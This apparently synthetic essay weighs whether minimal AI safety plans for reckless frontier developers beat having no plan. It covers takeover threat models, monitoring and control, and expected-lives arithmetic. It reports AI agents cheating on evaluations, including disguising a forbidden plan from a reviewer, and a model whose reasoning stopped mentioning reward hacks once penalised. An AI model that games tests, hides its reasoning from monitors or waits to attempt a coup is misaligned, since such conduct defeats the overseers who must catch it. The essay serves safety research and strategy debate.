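# The argument that a realistic AI safety plan beats having no plan

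## Where the argument comes from and what it claims

Some AI safety researchers say nobody should build very capable AI in a hurry and with too few precautions, but they write plans for companies that will do so. They argue that these companies will go ahead regardless, so a plan suited to bad conditions saves more lives in expectation than a better plan that no company would follow. The expected number of lives saved is the number at stake multiplied by the reduction in the probability of losing them. With billions of lives at stake, even a small reduction matters a lot, which is why the argument appeals even to people who dislike the plans.

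A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most of these plans address AI takeover, a catastrophe in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain control that people cannot take back. In a common scenario, a system with unrestricted access to the internet exploits security holes, copies itself until its copies rival the human population in effective numbers, and finds people it can manipulate into helping.

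A safety plan is a written account of what a developer or others would do to keep such systems from causing catastrophe. Anthropic has published a short plan on its Alignment Science Blog that uses bumpers as its central image. Staff would audit a new model with many methods in parallel. If they saw signs of misalignment, meaning aims the developer did not intend, they would look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the later, corrective stage of training) as far as necessary, and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why the problem is hard to solve.

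A developer with rivals close behind may not have time to try again. A minimal plan is a safety plan for reckless conditions, in which developers build frontier AI in a hurry, with precautions that their own advisers think inadequate. Under careful conditions, developers slow down, or governments make them, so that precautions can be adequate. A minimal plan asks for little time, money or cooperation, and its proponents admit that it leaves a large risk.

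### Magma and the playbook

The minimal plan grew out of a thought experiment in Ajeya Cotra's 2022 *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra described how an imaginary company, Magma, might build transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off an explosion in science and technology, with very little innovation in method. Magma would train one large neural network on a wide range of tasks and reward it when human judges liked the result. Cotra argued that this route probably ends in AI takeover unless somebody takes specific measures to prevent it.

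Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, borrowed the hypothetical company Magma for *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) and a companion piece. He supposed that Magma could build transformative AI within a year, in a world otherwise much like today's, and that rivals would need between six months and two years to deploy anything comparable. This lead time is how long Magma could pause before a rival caught up. Karnofsky weighed the risk that Magma's systems take over if it deploys them (action risk) against the risk that a less careful company deploys worse ones if Magma holds back (inaction risk).

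These assumptions are fairly favorable. Karnofsky has Magma work alongside an international monitoring agency, and he stipulates that both have good intentions and act well. But one footnote contains a short version of the later argument. Magma might reason that its systems have a real chance of causing a global catastrophe, but that if it stands by, others will deploy systems with a greater chance of causing one. Karnofsky wanted a high bar for that reasoning, because any actor is prone to believe that the world is better off if it moves first. He was writing about deploying a dangerous system, where the risk is plain. Later writers used the same reasoning to justify writing a plan, which looks far less risky.

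In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky argued that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem barely grow in size or influence. He also came to prefer the word "playbook" to "plan". He reasoned that founding a company takes a plan because it fails by default and several things have to go right together, but he did not think AI risk was like that. His playbook had four plays: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He chose them so that a little success with one would help a little even if people neglected the others.

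Karnofsky found building a careful AI company the hardest strategy to defend, and he disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic. Critics say that anyone who helps such a company is part of the problem. Karnofsky replied that most people who push AI forward don't believe in the risk or don't care about it, so they would not slow down just because worried people stayed away. This reply is one of the clearest early statements of the view that safety plans should take AI development as a given.

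### Shlegeris's preface

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, he described his favourite plan for a company in Magma's position, drawing heavily on Karnofsky.

He began from the same trade-off and called its two sides inaction risk and accident risk. A company that never uses its AI is safe from it but may fall victim to somebody else's. Using the AI as fully as possible gives the company the most help against rivals' systems, but also gives the AI its best opportunity for a coup. Plans lie on a spectrum between these extremes, and each step towards caution lowers accident risk but raises inaction risk. The best plan minimizes the total of the two risks.

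Magma has choices only because it has slack, meaning it can run less efficiently than it might without immediately losing the race. Shlegeris listed ways to use this slack. Magma could pay people to do some jobs it might have given to AI, or run weaker models at greater cost. It could train models to imitate human answers instead of rewarding them for answers people like, because such rewards make models more capable but also teach them to lie when a lie would please people. Magma would have none of these options if any loss of speed meant losing the race.

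Shlegeris's plan was simple and addressed two ways ordinary training can go wrong. Human judges may fail to notice that an answer manipulates them, so he proposed that they use AI to help them check AI. A model may also behave well in training and wait until deployment to attempt a coup, so he proposed repeatedly staging fake opportunities for a coup and watching what the model does. He would also train models to report their own takeover attempts, and keep them away from decisions where a single bad answer could be catastrophic. He offered no guarantee that any of this works, and said the situation was not clearly fine, "though it also seems maybe okay".

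When he published the transcript, he added a preface because his tone now struck him as far too relaxed. He wrote that if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years after following this kind of plan, the chance of AI takeover would be something like 10 to 20 per cent. He thought it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that much risk on the world, and he did not think getting the benefits a decade sooner justified it. In his view, the plan made sense only for developers in exceptionally dire circumstances, which would result from a massive failure of coordination. Even then, he thought they should almost always put a lot of effort into finding another option.

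Explaining why he described it, he admitted that 10 to 20 per cent had come to feel low because his own estimate of the danger had once been much higher and he spent his time arguing with people whose estimates still were. Conversations with two colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt and Beth Barnes, corrected him. He also said that he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and that making the bad situation less likely was someone else's job.

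He had also grown more hopeful that developers could be more careful than was assumed in the talk. He wrote that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for coordination that would bring the overall risk down to 1 per cent. He suggested doing this by automating research over a decade instead of a year and by demanding much better arguments that a system is safe.

Shlegeris then defended the plan in a single sentence. He still thought it likely that "something even riskier will happen", so it was worth some effort to get developers to follow a plan at least as good as his, rather than "entirely focusing" on a better one. The word "entirely" makes the claim much narrower. He was arguing about how to split effort between a bad plan and a better one, and he did not dispute most of the case for the better one.

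The figure of 10 to 20 per cent is a personal judgement that isn't based on a model. In the talk he had put his overall probability of doom at about 25 per cent and said that it swung wildly from day to day. The defence still holds despite this uncertainty, because it requires only that the plan be less dangerous than what would probably happen without it.

### Less time and fewer friends

Later plans assumed tighter constraints on the developer. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research imagined a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and promises to follow his advice as long as it causes no more than three months' delay. He assumed that there would be no major breakthroughs in alignment techniques and that nobody would be willing to stop racing. His most urgent items included keeping the model's written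 reasoning legible to people, monitoring it closely, and securing the model against theft. He compared the result to planning a car by asking whether "we at least add" brakes, without getting as far as seat belts.

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, from the same month, used Magma again, as a company that is within a few months of the frontier and aims only to prevent takeover. Clymer defined takeover as the disempowerment of sovereign democratic governments, whether by people or by AI. He called his proposal "a dangerous plan for a dangerous world" and expected AI to automate AI research within three years, with vastly superhuman systems perhaps a year later.

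Clymer saw three possible outcomes for Magma. It might hand its research to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff, join a coordinated pause of more than about four months, or slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it. He preferred the pause if it was achievable. He advised Magma to advance its AI at close to full speed, giving up no more than about 5 per cent of that speed for safety, until AI made software research about three times faster. He reasoned that systems before that point are probably too weak to cause the worst disasters, that a stronger company has more influence and better tools for safety research, and that rivals were unlikely to slow down in response to Magma. He did list added competitive pressure as a downside.

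At about the same time, in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris described four situations in which a safety researcher might have to work, which differ in how cautious the developer can or will be.

- In the "safety case" regime, developers hold themselves to a standard that would make overall risk minimal if all of them met it. Shlegeris put this at less than a 1 per cent chance that the AI escapes in its first year of deployment, and less than 5 per cent if the AI tries fairly hard to subvert the safety measures.
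- In the rushed reasonable developer regime, the company means well but is in too great a hurry to apply precautions carefully or to err on the side of caution.
- In the rushed unreasonable developer regime, the company is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the existential war regime, the developer is fighting an enemy, human or AI, and would as soon lose to its own AI as to that enemy. It should then take much bigger risks.

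Most published discussion of safety standards assumes the first regime, which Shlegeris thought competition made unlikely. He urged more planning for the bad cases because, if powerful AI comes soon, at least some competitive companies will probably have this little will to deal with the danger, and because he thought a few people could substantially reduce it even there. His example was a company where ten worried employees have perhaps 3 per cent of the computing power. They must choose measures that need so few resources and cause so little disruption that the company finds it easier to tolerate the employees than to fire them. Other researchers disputed how much ten people could get done.

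The latest plan in this line is an alignment roadmap, published as a supplement to a far more hopeful document, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, published Plan A in 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is designed for careful conditions and relies on measures such as licensing the sale of AI chips and tracing those already sold. The group thinks inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of them, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt, two of the six authors named in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, supplied the roadmap, which is labelled a very rough draft. One author explained in a discussion of *AI 2040* that the roadmap takes the perspective of "Plan C", with much less lead time than Plan A.

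Under Plan C, a responsible company leads its rivals by one to twelve months. Its leaders will make large sacrifices to avoid AI takeover, including slowing down for several months, but they lean towards pressing on and will accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. Under the roadmap, they build up to AI that could run AI research and safety work by itself, then stop and spend most of their lead making it trustworthy. They then hand it the management of everything that follows, keeping a little of the lead in reserve so that the AI does not have to rush.

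Larsen and Greenblatt call takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of following their plan, because the resources they assume are too small for anything better. They also expect developers to act much less reasonably in practice. Shlegeris's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent rests on different assumptions, so the gap between the two does not show that the outlook worsened by that much in three years. But the roadmap is an extreme case of the defenders' argument. If a plan can be worth following even when it is more likely to fail than succeed, its value lies entirely in the comparison with what would happen otherwise.

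### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order. The version below combines what they wrote with what they needed to assume.

1. The development of very capable AI will proceed, whatever the people who fear it advise.
2. It will probably proceed under reckless conditions.
3. Under those conditions, partial precautions lower the risk of takeover.
4. Someone will carry the precautions out.
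5. Making the plan does not itself worsen the conditions.

Therefore a plan for reckless conditions is better than no plan.

The conclusion is only that a realistic safety plan is better than no plan, not that AI development under such a plan is acceptable. Shlegeris denied that it was. The comparison depends on what "no plan" means, and it could mean several quite different things.

The defenders state the first premise openly, though often as a working assumption. Hobbhahn called it conservative to suppose that nobody will stop racing. The assumption does keep a planner from counting on help that may never come, but it is not conservative as a premise in this argument, because a minimal plan looks better the more firmly one assumes that the race is fixed. One of his readers pointed out that a plan that takes government inaction for granted also leaves out the work that might make governments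 act. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) defends the assumption by arguing that strategy should fit the government that exists and not an idealised one, and cites a recent conflict between the US Department of War and Anthropic. That conflict is a fair reason to doubt a strategy in which government leads, but it is weaker evidence that nothing can slow development down.

The second premise is also explicit, in Shlegeris's remark that something riskier is likely and in the roadmap's forecast that developers will act less reasonably than its plan proposes. Both are expectations from people who know the companies well, stated without showing how they were derived.

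Karnofsky and Shlegeris both argue for the third premise. Karnofsky's plays help in proportion to their success, and Shlegeris thinks most safety measures are matters of degree. Hobbhahn at first wrote as if leaving out any of his most urgent items would very likely bring catastrophe. When a reader objected, he conceded that he meant only that the risk without them would clearly exceed what humanity should accept. The concession helps the argument's defenders, since a list of measures that works only when complete is of little use to a company that will adopt half of it.

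Some plans have that all-or-nothing form. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's plan of April 2025 depends, and the plan could fail if any one of them does not hold. If eight independent conditions each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. Even where precautions reduce risk by degrees, the reductions may be small. In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a reply to Karnofsky, the two writers gave Magma a 25 and a 56 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. They thought doubling the effort spent on reducing the risk would change that risk by about 3 and 0.4 per cent of its level.

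The defenders state the fourth premise only in part, and it is in tension with the second, because the more reckless the conditions, the less likely anyone is to carry out a plan for them. Shlegeris acknowledged this in 2023. He said he did not feel good about one assumption behind his research, that companies would handle alignment sensibly, and he allowed that it might be a terrible mistake. *Ten people on the inside* seems to be an attempt to address this problem by asking what a handful of employees could do without the company's goodwill. The roadmap again assumes a responsible leader, though it predicts less responsible behaviour in practice. A minimal plan therefore has to require little enough that the kind of company that makes it necessary would carry it out, and a plan written for a conscientious company in a hurry may be no use to a careless one.

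The fifth premise is almost never stated. Shlegeris comes close to stating it when he leaves preventing bad conditions to others, a division of labour that is harmless only if his work does not make theirs harder. Clymer considers the competitive pressure that Magma's speed would create, but not the possible effects of publishing a plan that recommends such speed. The closest thing to a defence is Karnofsky's claim that AI builders pay no attention to worried people, but that claim concerns whether to join a company. The premise as worded is also stronger than the argument needs. A plan could make reckless conditions somewhat more likely and still save lives on balance, if it helped enough once those conditions arrived. Larsen and Greenblatt do look for ways out of the conditions they assume, through measures to buy time and make a better plan possible.

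## Estimating how many expected lives a plan saves

A plan for reckless conditions saves nobody unless those conditions arrive, developers follow the plan in them, and following it makes a catastrophe less likely. Multiplying the three gives the plan's benefit:

benefit = p × a × r

Here p is the probability of reckless conditions, a is the probability that developers follow the plan if those conditions arise, and r is how many percentage points the risk of catastrophe falls if they do. Multiplying the three gives the fall in total risk, and multiplying that by the number of people alive gives the expected number of lives saved.

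### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that conditions are reckless, and that without a plan the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent in reckless conditions and 5 per cent in careful ones. The total risk without a plan is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5, or 25 per cent.

This example compares a strong plan with a weak one. The strong plan would cut the risk by 10 percentage points if developers followed it, and there is an even chance that they would. That cut would bring the risk in reckless conditions down to 20 per cent, the top of the range Shlegeris gave for companies that follow a plan like his. The weak plan would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, and there is only a 20 per cent chance that developers would follow it.

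| | Strong plan | Weak plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that developers follow it (a) | 50% | 20% |
| Fall in risk if they do (r) | 10 points | 5 points |
| Fall in total risk (p × a × r) | 4 points | 0.8 points |
| Expected lives saved, out of 8.3 billion | 332 million | 66 million |
| Fall in p that would save as many | 16 points | 3.2 points |

These figures assume that a catastrophe kills everyone. An AI takeover might not. If it killed half of humanity on average, both numbers of lives would halve.

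The strong plan saves nearly as many expected lives as there are people in the United States. But with 8.3 billion lives at stake, almost any reduction in the risk saves an enormous number of expected lives, so the size of this figure is a poor reason to choose the plan over another use of the same effort. The obvious alternative is to make careful conditions more likely. In the example, the risk is 25 points lower in careful conditions than in reckless ones, so each point of probability moved from reckless to careful lowers the total risk by a quarter of a point. The alternative would have to lower p, the probability of reckless conditions, from 80 to 64 per cent to match the strong plan, but only to 76.8 per cent to match the weak plan.

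Sixteen points is a lot to expect from any one project in world politics, and 3.2 points is easier to imagine. The comparison is fair only if both sides cover the same amount of work. Everyone who writes the strong plan, builds the tools for it and carries it out shares the credit for its 4 points, so someone who writes a blog post can't claim all of them. The comparison also depends on skills, because an engineer who is good at monitoring AI systems may be no use in a campaign for a treaty.

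The formula doesn't force a choice between planning for reckless conditions and making them less likely. Each makes the other a little less valuable, because a plan matters less if reckless conditions are less likely, and avoiding those conditions matters less if a plan has made them safer. In the example, the strong plan and a 16-point shift would each lower the total risk by 4 points alone and by 7.2 points together, so the overlap loses only 0.8 points. This supports Shlegeris's modest claim that people should not work entirely on the better plan, though it doesn't support working entirely on the worse one.

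Because the formula multiplies its inputs, optimism about each one compounds. If each of the three inputs for the strong plan is really half as large as its author supposes, the benefit is an eighth as large, or half a point. Some people who have thought about r also put it very low. On a risk of 30 per cent, the estimates of the two writers who answered Karnofsky come to only 0.9 and 0.12 points, far below even the weak plan's 5 points. However, they were judging a doubling of existing effort, and going from no plan to some plan may well achieve more.

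### Whether a careless company would follow the plan

How likely a company is to follow a plan depends partly on how much the plan demands of people who don't care about it. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagined ten worried employees working among such people, at a company that gives lip service to AI risk in general but does not take misalignment seriously. He also assumed that the company is a "do-ocracy", in which people may build roughly what they like.

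Other people will roll back a safety measure that makes their work harder, but the ten can build measures as complicated as they like, as long as the complexity stays inside their own team. This is one reason Shlegeris favours research on AI control, which means measures such as monitoring that should limit the damage even if an AI system is trying to get round them.

He also expected far more worried people outside the company than inside it, so he wanted outsiders to produce work that the ten could import. If the careless company leads the field, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can use over making their own systems safer. If several companies are equally advanced and only some are careless, the ten should focus on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research for the public benefit to people elsewhere.

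Critics first questioned the assumption that the ten would get 3 per cent of the company's computing power. One of the people who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his estimate to that figure explained that ten researchers out of about a thousand would get 1 per cent by headcount. He thought they could get more because other people would want some of the same things, such as monitoring of how staff use the models. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, lowered the 1 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, reasoning that a safety team needs less computing power than a team building stronger models and that the company would presumably value the safety team's work less. Another reader suggested multiplying a company's actual spending on computing by 3 per cent and asking whether a rushed company would give that much money to a subject it didn't care about.

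The tenfold disagreement matters little, because Shah thought people could do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent. His main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making other people's work harder, and he counted even pestering colleagues for information. He thought Shlegeris vastly underestimated how complicated production systems are and how many constraints their builders face. A defender of the proposal replied that Shah was generalising from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten people would work mainly on models the company uses internally. Another reader sided with Shah and argued that people in a hurried company move on as soon as something just about works, and that anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

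Shah allowed one exception, asynchronous monitoring of models inside the company. The monitor reads records of what a model did after the fact, so nobody has to wait for its approval. He thought this would still disturb some people's work, but probably not much, and that the ten could combine it with analyses the company wants. Someone else suggested safety measures that improve the product, such as catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules.

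Shah's exception suggests estimating *a* separately for each measure in a plan. A careless company might well allow monitoring after the fact. It is much less likely to keep its models away from high-stakes decisions, as Shlegeris proposed in his 2023 talk, because that changes what the company can sell or do. But monitoring lowers the risk only if somebody acts on what it finds, and taking a valuable model out of use is among the most disruptive safety measures. The ten may therefore find it easy to set up monitoring but impossible to get the company to respond to the results.

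It also matters who the ten are. Shah thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, and a defender of the proposal agreed that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. They would also have to stay at the company. Shlegeris said most of the people he knew who had left AI companies because the companies weren't cautious enough had found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. He usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. Another reader said the company could shut the ten out without firing them by keeping information from moving between teams, no longer hiring people who worry about misalignment, or letting AI do so much of the work that a small trusted group runs the most dangerous project in secret.

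All these obstacles are worse at careless companies, which is also where a plan could do the most good, since a conscientious company in a hurry would have taken many of the precautions anyway. It is therefore a mistake to multiply an average a by an average r. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind of company is equally likely to be building the decisive system. The conscientious one has an 80 per cent chance of following the plan, which would lower the risk by 4 points. The careless one has a 10 per cent chance, and the plan would lower the risk by 16 points. The averages are 45 per cent and 10 points, which multiply to 4.5 points. But after halving for the equal chance that each is building the system, the conscientious company contributes 1.6 points and the careless one 0.8, for a total of 2.4, so multiplying the averages nearly doubles the apparent benefit.

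If several companies have similarly advanced AI and any of them could lose control of it, r has to be the fall in the total risk to the world, which is smaller than the fall in the risk from the company that follows the plan. Suppose three companies each have an independent 11 per cent chance of causing a takeover. The total risk is then a little under 30 per cent. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls to about 25 per cent, and if all three do, it falls to about 16 per cent. A plan that only one company adopts therefore leaves most of the risk in place, however well it works there.

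### What cheap precautions have achieved

The case for a reasonably high r is stronger than it was when Shlegeris described his ten employees, because there is now direct evidence that some precautions take very few resources. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults in small open models, including deception, power seeking, falling for jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which in this study meant giving in to a user's stated belief.

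Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, and train the model for about half an hour on a single high-end chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

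share closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that starts at 40 out of 100 and reaches 70 has closed half the gap to 100. For each fault, the researchers took the geometric mean of the shares from three to five tests, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. They excluded any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. For every fault, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had not been working towards, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better on almost every fault in Petri, an automated audit that holds a conversation with a model and tries to draw out bad behaviour. They beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which those researchers had ideas, though the comparison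 favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Each agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. Ten people with 0.3 per cent of a large company's computing power could afford that many times over.

A smaller experiment came closer to what the plans describe, where today's AI helps to align a stronger successor. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had been through only part of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found about 2,400 training examples that brought the model to 65 per cent on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

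These results raise a more clearly than they raise r. They show that a company could fix known faults with little time or money, though the ten would still need permission to retrain the main model, because that changes the product. There is no established way to convert a better score on a deception test into percentage points of takeover risk, and there are reasons to expect that even a large improvement in the score would reduce the risk only slightly. An agent can only work on faults that someone has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no test because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only when a model works by itself for days, which makes experiments slow. They also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks, and a company in a race would be keen to do such training.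 The model that Shlegeris feared most, one that behaves well until it has a real chance of a coup, could pass all of these tests.

The benefit also depends on the study's precautions. When the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most often an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but some built training data to imitate the test, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Because the researchers were looking for cheating, none of it produced a method that the study reported. A careless company that copied the training but skipped the checking would get a smaller benefit, perhaps without knowing it.

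Google had an accident of roughly this kind, in which a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly affected a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as its designers intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its answers associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

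If the 26 per cent is a fair measure of the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the penalty by what the model wrote would have thought the problem was shrinking. The experiment gives decent evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, because in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model kept mentioning them about as often as before. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since a model may learn more of them as training goes on.

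Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This complicates a minimal plan, because Hobbhahn put legible reasoning and close monitoring near the top of his list. A hurried company could discourage bad behaviour in training, as a sensible plan might recommend, and thereby make the monitor that the plan depends on less able to detect it, so the benefits of the two precautions can't simply be added together.

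*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the same danger on a larger scale, when developers use AI to do alignment research on the next AI. The project could fail because the AI sabotages it, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case the developers at least know that they have failed. But the research and the safety assessment built on it could also look convincing while containing critical mistakes that neither people nor AI notice. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to cause harm, because many of the tasks are fuzzy and hard to check. The developers would then go ahead, wrongly believing they had succeeded. Several of the minimal plans, including the roadmap by Larsen and Greenblatt, end by handing safety research to AI, so they face this problem directly.

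A careful estimate of r therefore has to include the chance that r is negative. Suppose the weak plan usually lowers the risk by 5 points but sometimes gives a company false confidence and raises it by 10. If the chance of false confidence is 10 per cent, the average benefit drops from 5 points to 3.5. If the chance is one in three, the average benefit is zero. The evidence from Google and from Chen and colleagues doesn't show how large this chance is, but it suggests that a company can lower it by testing a fix on something other than the measure the fix was designed to improve.

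### When a safety measure works and still makes things worse

A safety measure can fail by creating false confidence. In *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that a measure can also succeed at its job and still do harm. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, and a fall from higher up is more likely to kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

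Their argument about AI rests on three assumptions:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen at some point. They suggest counting any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is likely to have reached by its first failure.

If one also accepts that people should not do what they expect to make things worse, it follows that they should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone can believe. But they find it hard to say which assumption is false.

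A natural objection is that this argument would count against all safety work, even sterilising a scalpel, because every precaution leaves some failure still to come. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the argument applies only where preventing small failures lets something grow more dangerous, and a clean scalpel or a locked door doesn't become more dangerous the longer it works. Aircraft checklists may have made larger aircraft possible and so led to deadlier crashes, but most people think air travel is worth that. This is a good answer for medicine and aviation. Within AI, the argument still counts against a great deal of safety work, including most of what the minimal plans propose, and such a sweeping conclusion is a reason to examine its assumptions closely. It doesn't count against a pause, which stops AI from growing more dangerous. One reader complained that Cappelen and colleagues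 had overlooked this, although halting is the main safety measure that some campaigners want. They do mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

The first assumption is the weakest one to use against a minimal plan, because whether failure is certain depends on how long the danger lasts. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent each year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40 per cent over ten years and 99 per cent over a century. Halving the yearly risk lowers the ten-year chance to about 22 per cent, but the chance over a century is still 92 per cent. Most of these plans are meant to get a company through a few dangerous years, until it can pause or hand over to AI it has good reason to trust. In the worked example, the risk in reckless conditions was 30 per cent, so disaster was less likely than not even then.

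Cappelen and colleagues would call this view Optimism, and they doubt that safety can keep ahead of increasingly powerful AI. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and switches, which can only become so reliable. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if safety and danger grow at the same rate, chance will eventually put danger ahead, with worse results the later it happens. These are fair objections if safety has to keep ahead indefinitely. They are much weaker against a three-year plan, provided the three years end in something safer, but they apply fully to a plan that doesn't explain how the danger ends.

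The second assumption fails for measures that also reduce the harm from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a climber who gets handles fixed to the rock. They accept that she could be better off with the handles, which help her climb higher but also give her something to grab if she falls. AI control is a bit similar. Monitoring may encourage a company to use a more capable model, but it also gives the company a chance to catch that model before it does the most damage.

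The third assumption conflicts with the defenders' starting point, which is that companies will build very capable AI whatever the people who fear it advise. If that is right, the climber will go up with or without chalk. Another reader made roughly this point, noting that people seem to be rushing in even where they know of no promising alignment method. Safety measures raise the height of the fall only if they encourage companies to go faster, which would be a feedback effect, or prevent an early accident that would have stopped the climb.

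Preventing an early accident could increase expected deaths if the accident would have stopped AI development. Suppose that without any precautions there is a 50 per cent chance of an early accident that kills a million people and frightens governments into stopping AI development for good. If there is no accident, companies go on to build much stronger systems, with a 30 per cent chance that everyone dies. The expected death toll is about 1.25 billion. Now suppose that a plan cuts the chance of the early accident to 10 per cent. The chance of reaching the more dangerous stage rises from 50 to 90 per cent, so the plan saves lives overall only if it also cuts the later risk from 30 per cent to below about 17 per cent. If the accident would not have stopped development, any reduction in either risk saves lives in expectation.

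There is little reason to count on such a convenient accident. A small disaster might lead only to a patch for the fault that caused it, and Cappelen and colleagues admit they have no conclusive argument against the possibility that only a large one would end the climb. Deliberately leaving people exposed to a small disaster would also be hard to defend. Still, the example shows that fixes for sycophancy, jailbreaks and other visible faults deserve the most suspicion. They have the best experimental support, but they are also the most likely to remove early warnings without reducing the later danger. A plan made up mostly of such fixes could have a high a and very good test results but an r close to zero.

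## Choosing what to compare the plan with

Anyone who says a plan lowers the risk is comparing a world with the plan to a world without it. In the worked example, the risk in reckless conditions was 30 per cent without a plan, but the example did not specify what people would be doing instead. Perhaps nobody takes any precautions, or the company's staff improvise. There may already be a stricter plan that nobody will follow, or whoever would write the minimal plan may have something else to work on. Any of these could be the baseline for comparison, and the same plan can look very good against one baseline and useless against another.

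### Four meanings of "no plan"

The argument easily succeeds if nobody would otherwise take any precautions, because almost any sensible measure would be an improvement. But that baseline is unlikely, since frontier developers employ safety staff and have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions. A company careless enough to take no precautions would probably ignore a minimal plan too.

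Improvisation is a more realistic baseline. Suppose the risk is 30 per cent with no precautions and 24 per cent if staff improvise. The strong plan brought the risk down to 20 per cent, so compared with improvisation it reduces the risk by 4 percentage points instead of 10. The weak plan brought it down only to 25 per cent, so staff who followed it instead of using their own judgement would make things slightly worse. It could still help if they treated it as a minimum and added to it.

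Companies' published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks, give some idea of how much staff would have to improvise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent overall and 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, the category that includes AI takeover. Companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Google DeepMind, for instance, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" without specifying any. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, reviewed five companies' documents and concluded in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that the leading companies have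 not outlined an adequate strategy for catastrophic risk.

So a minimal plan could help a lot. But Stelling and colleagues could score only what companies had put in writing, and they warn that a company's actual practice may be better or worse.

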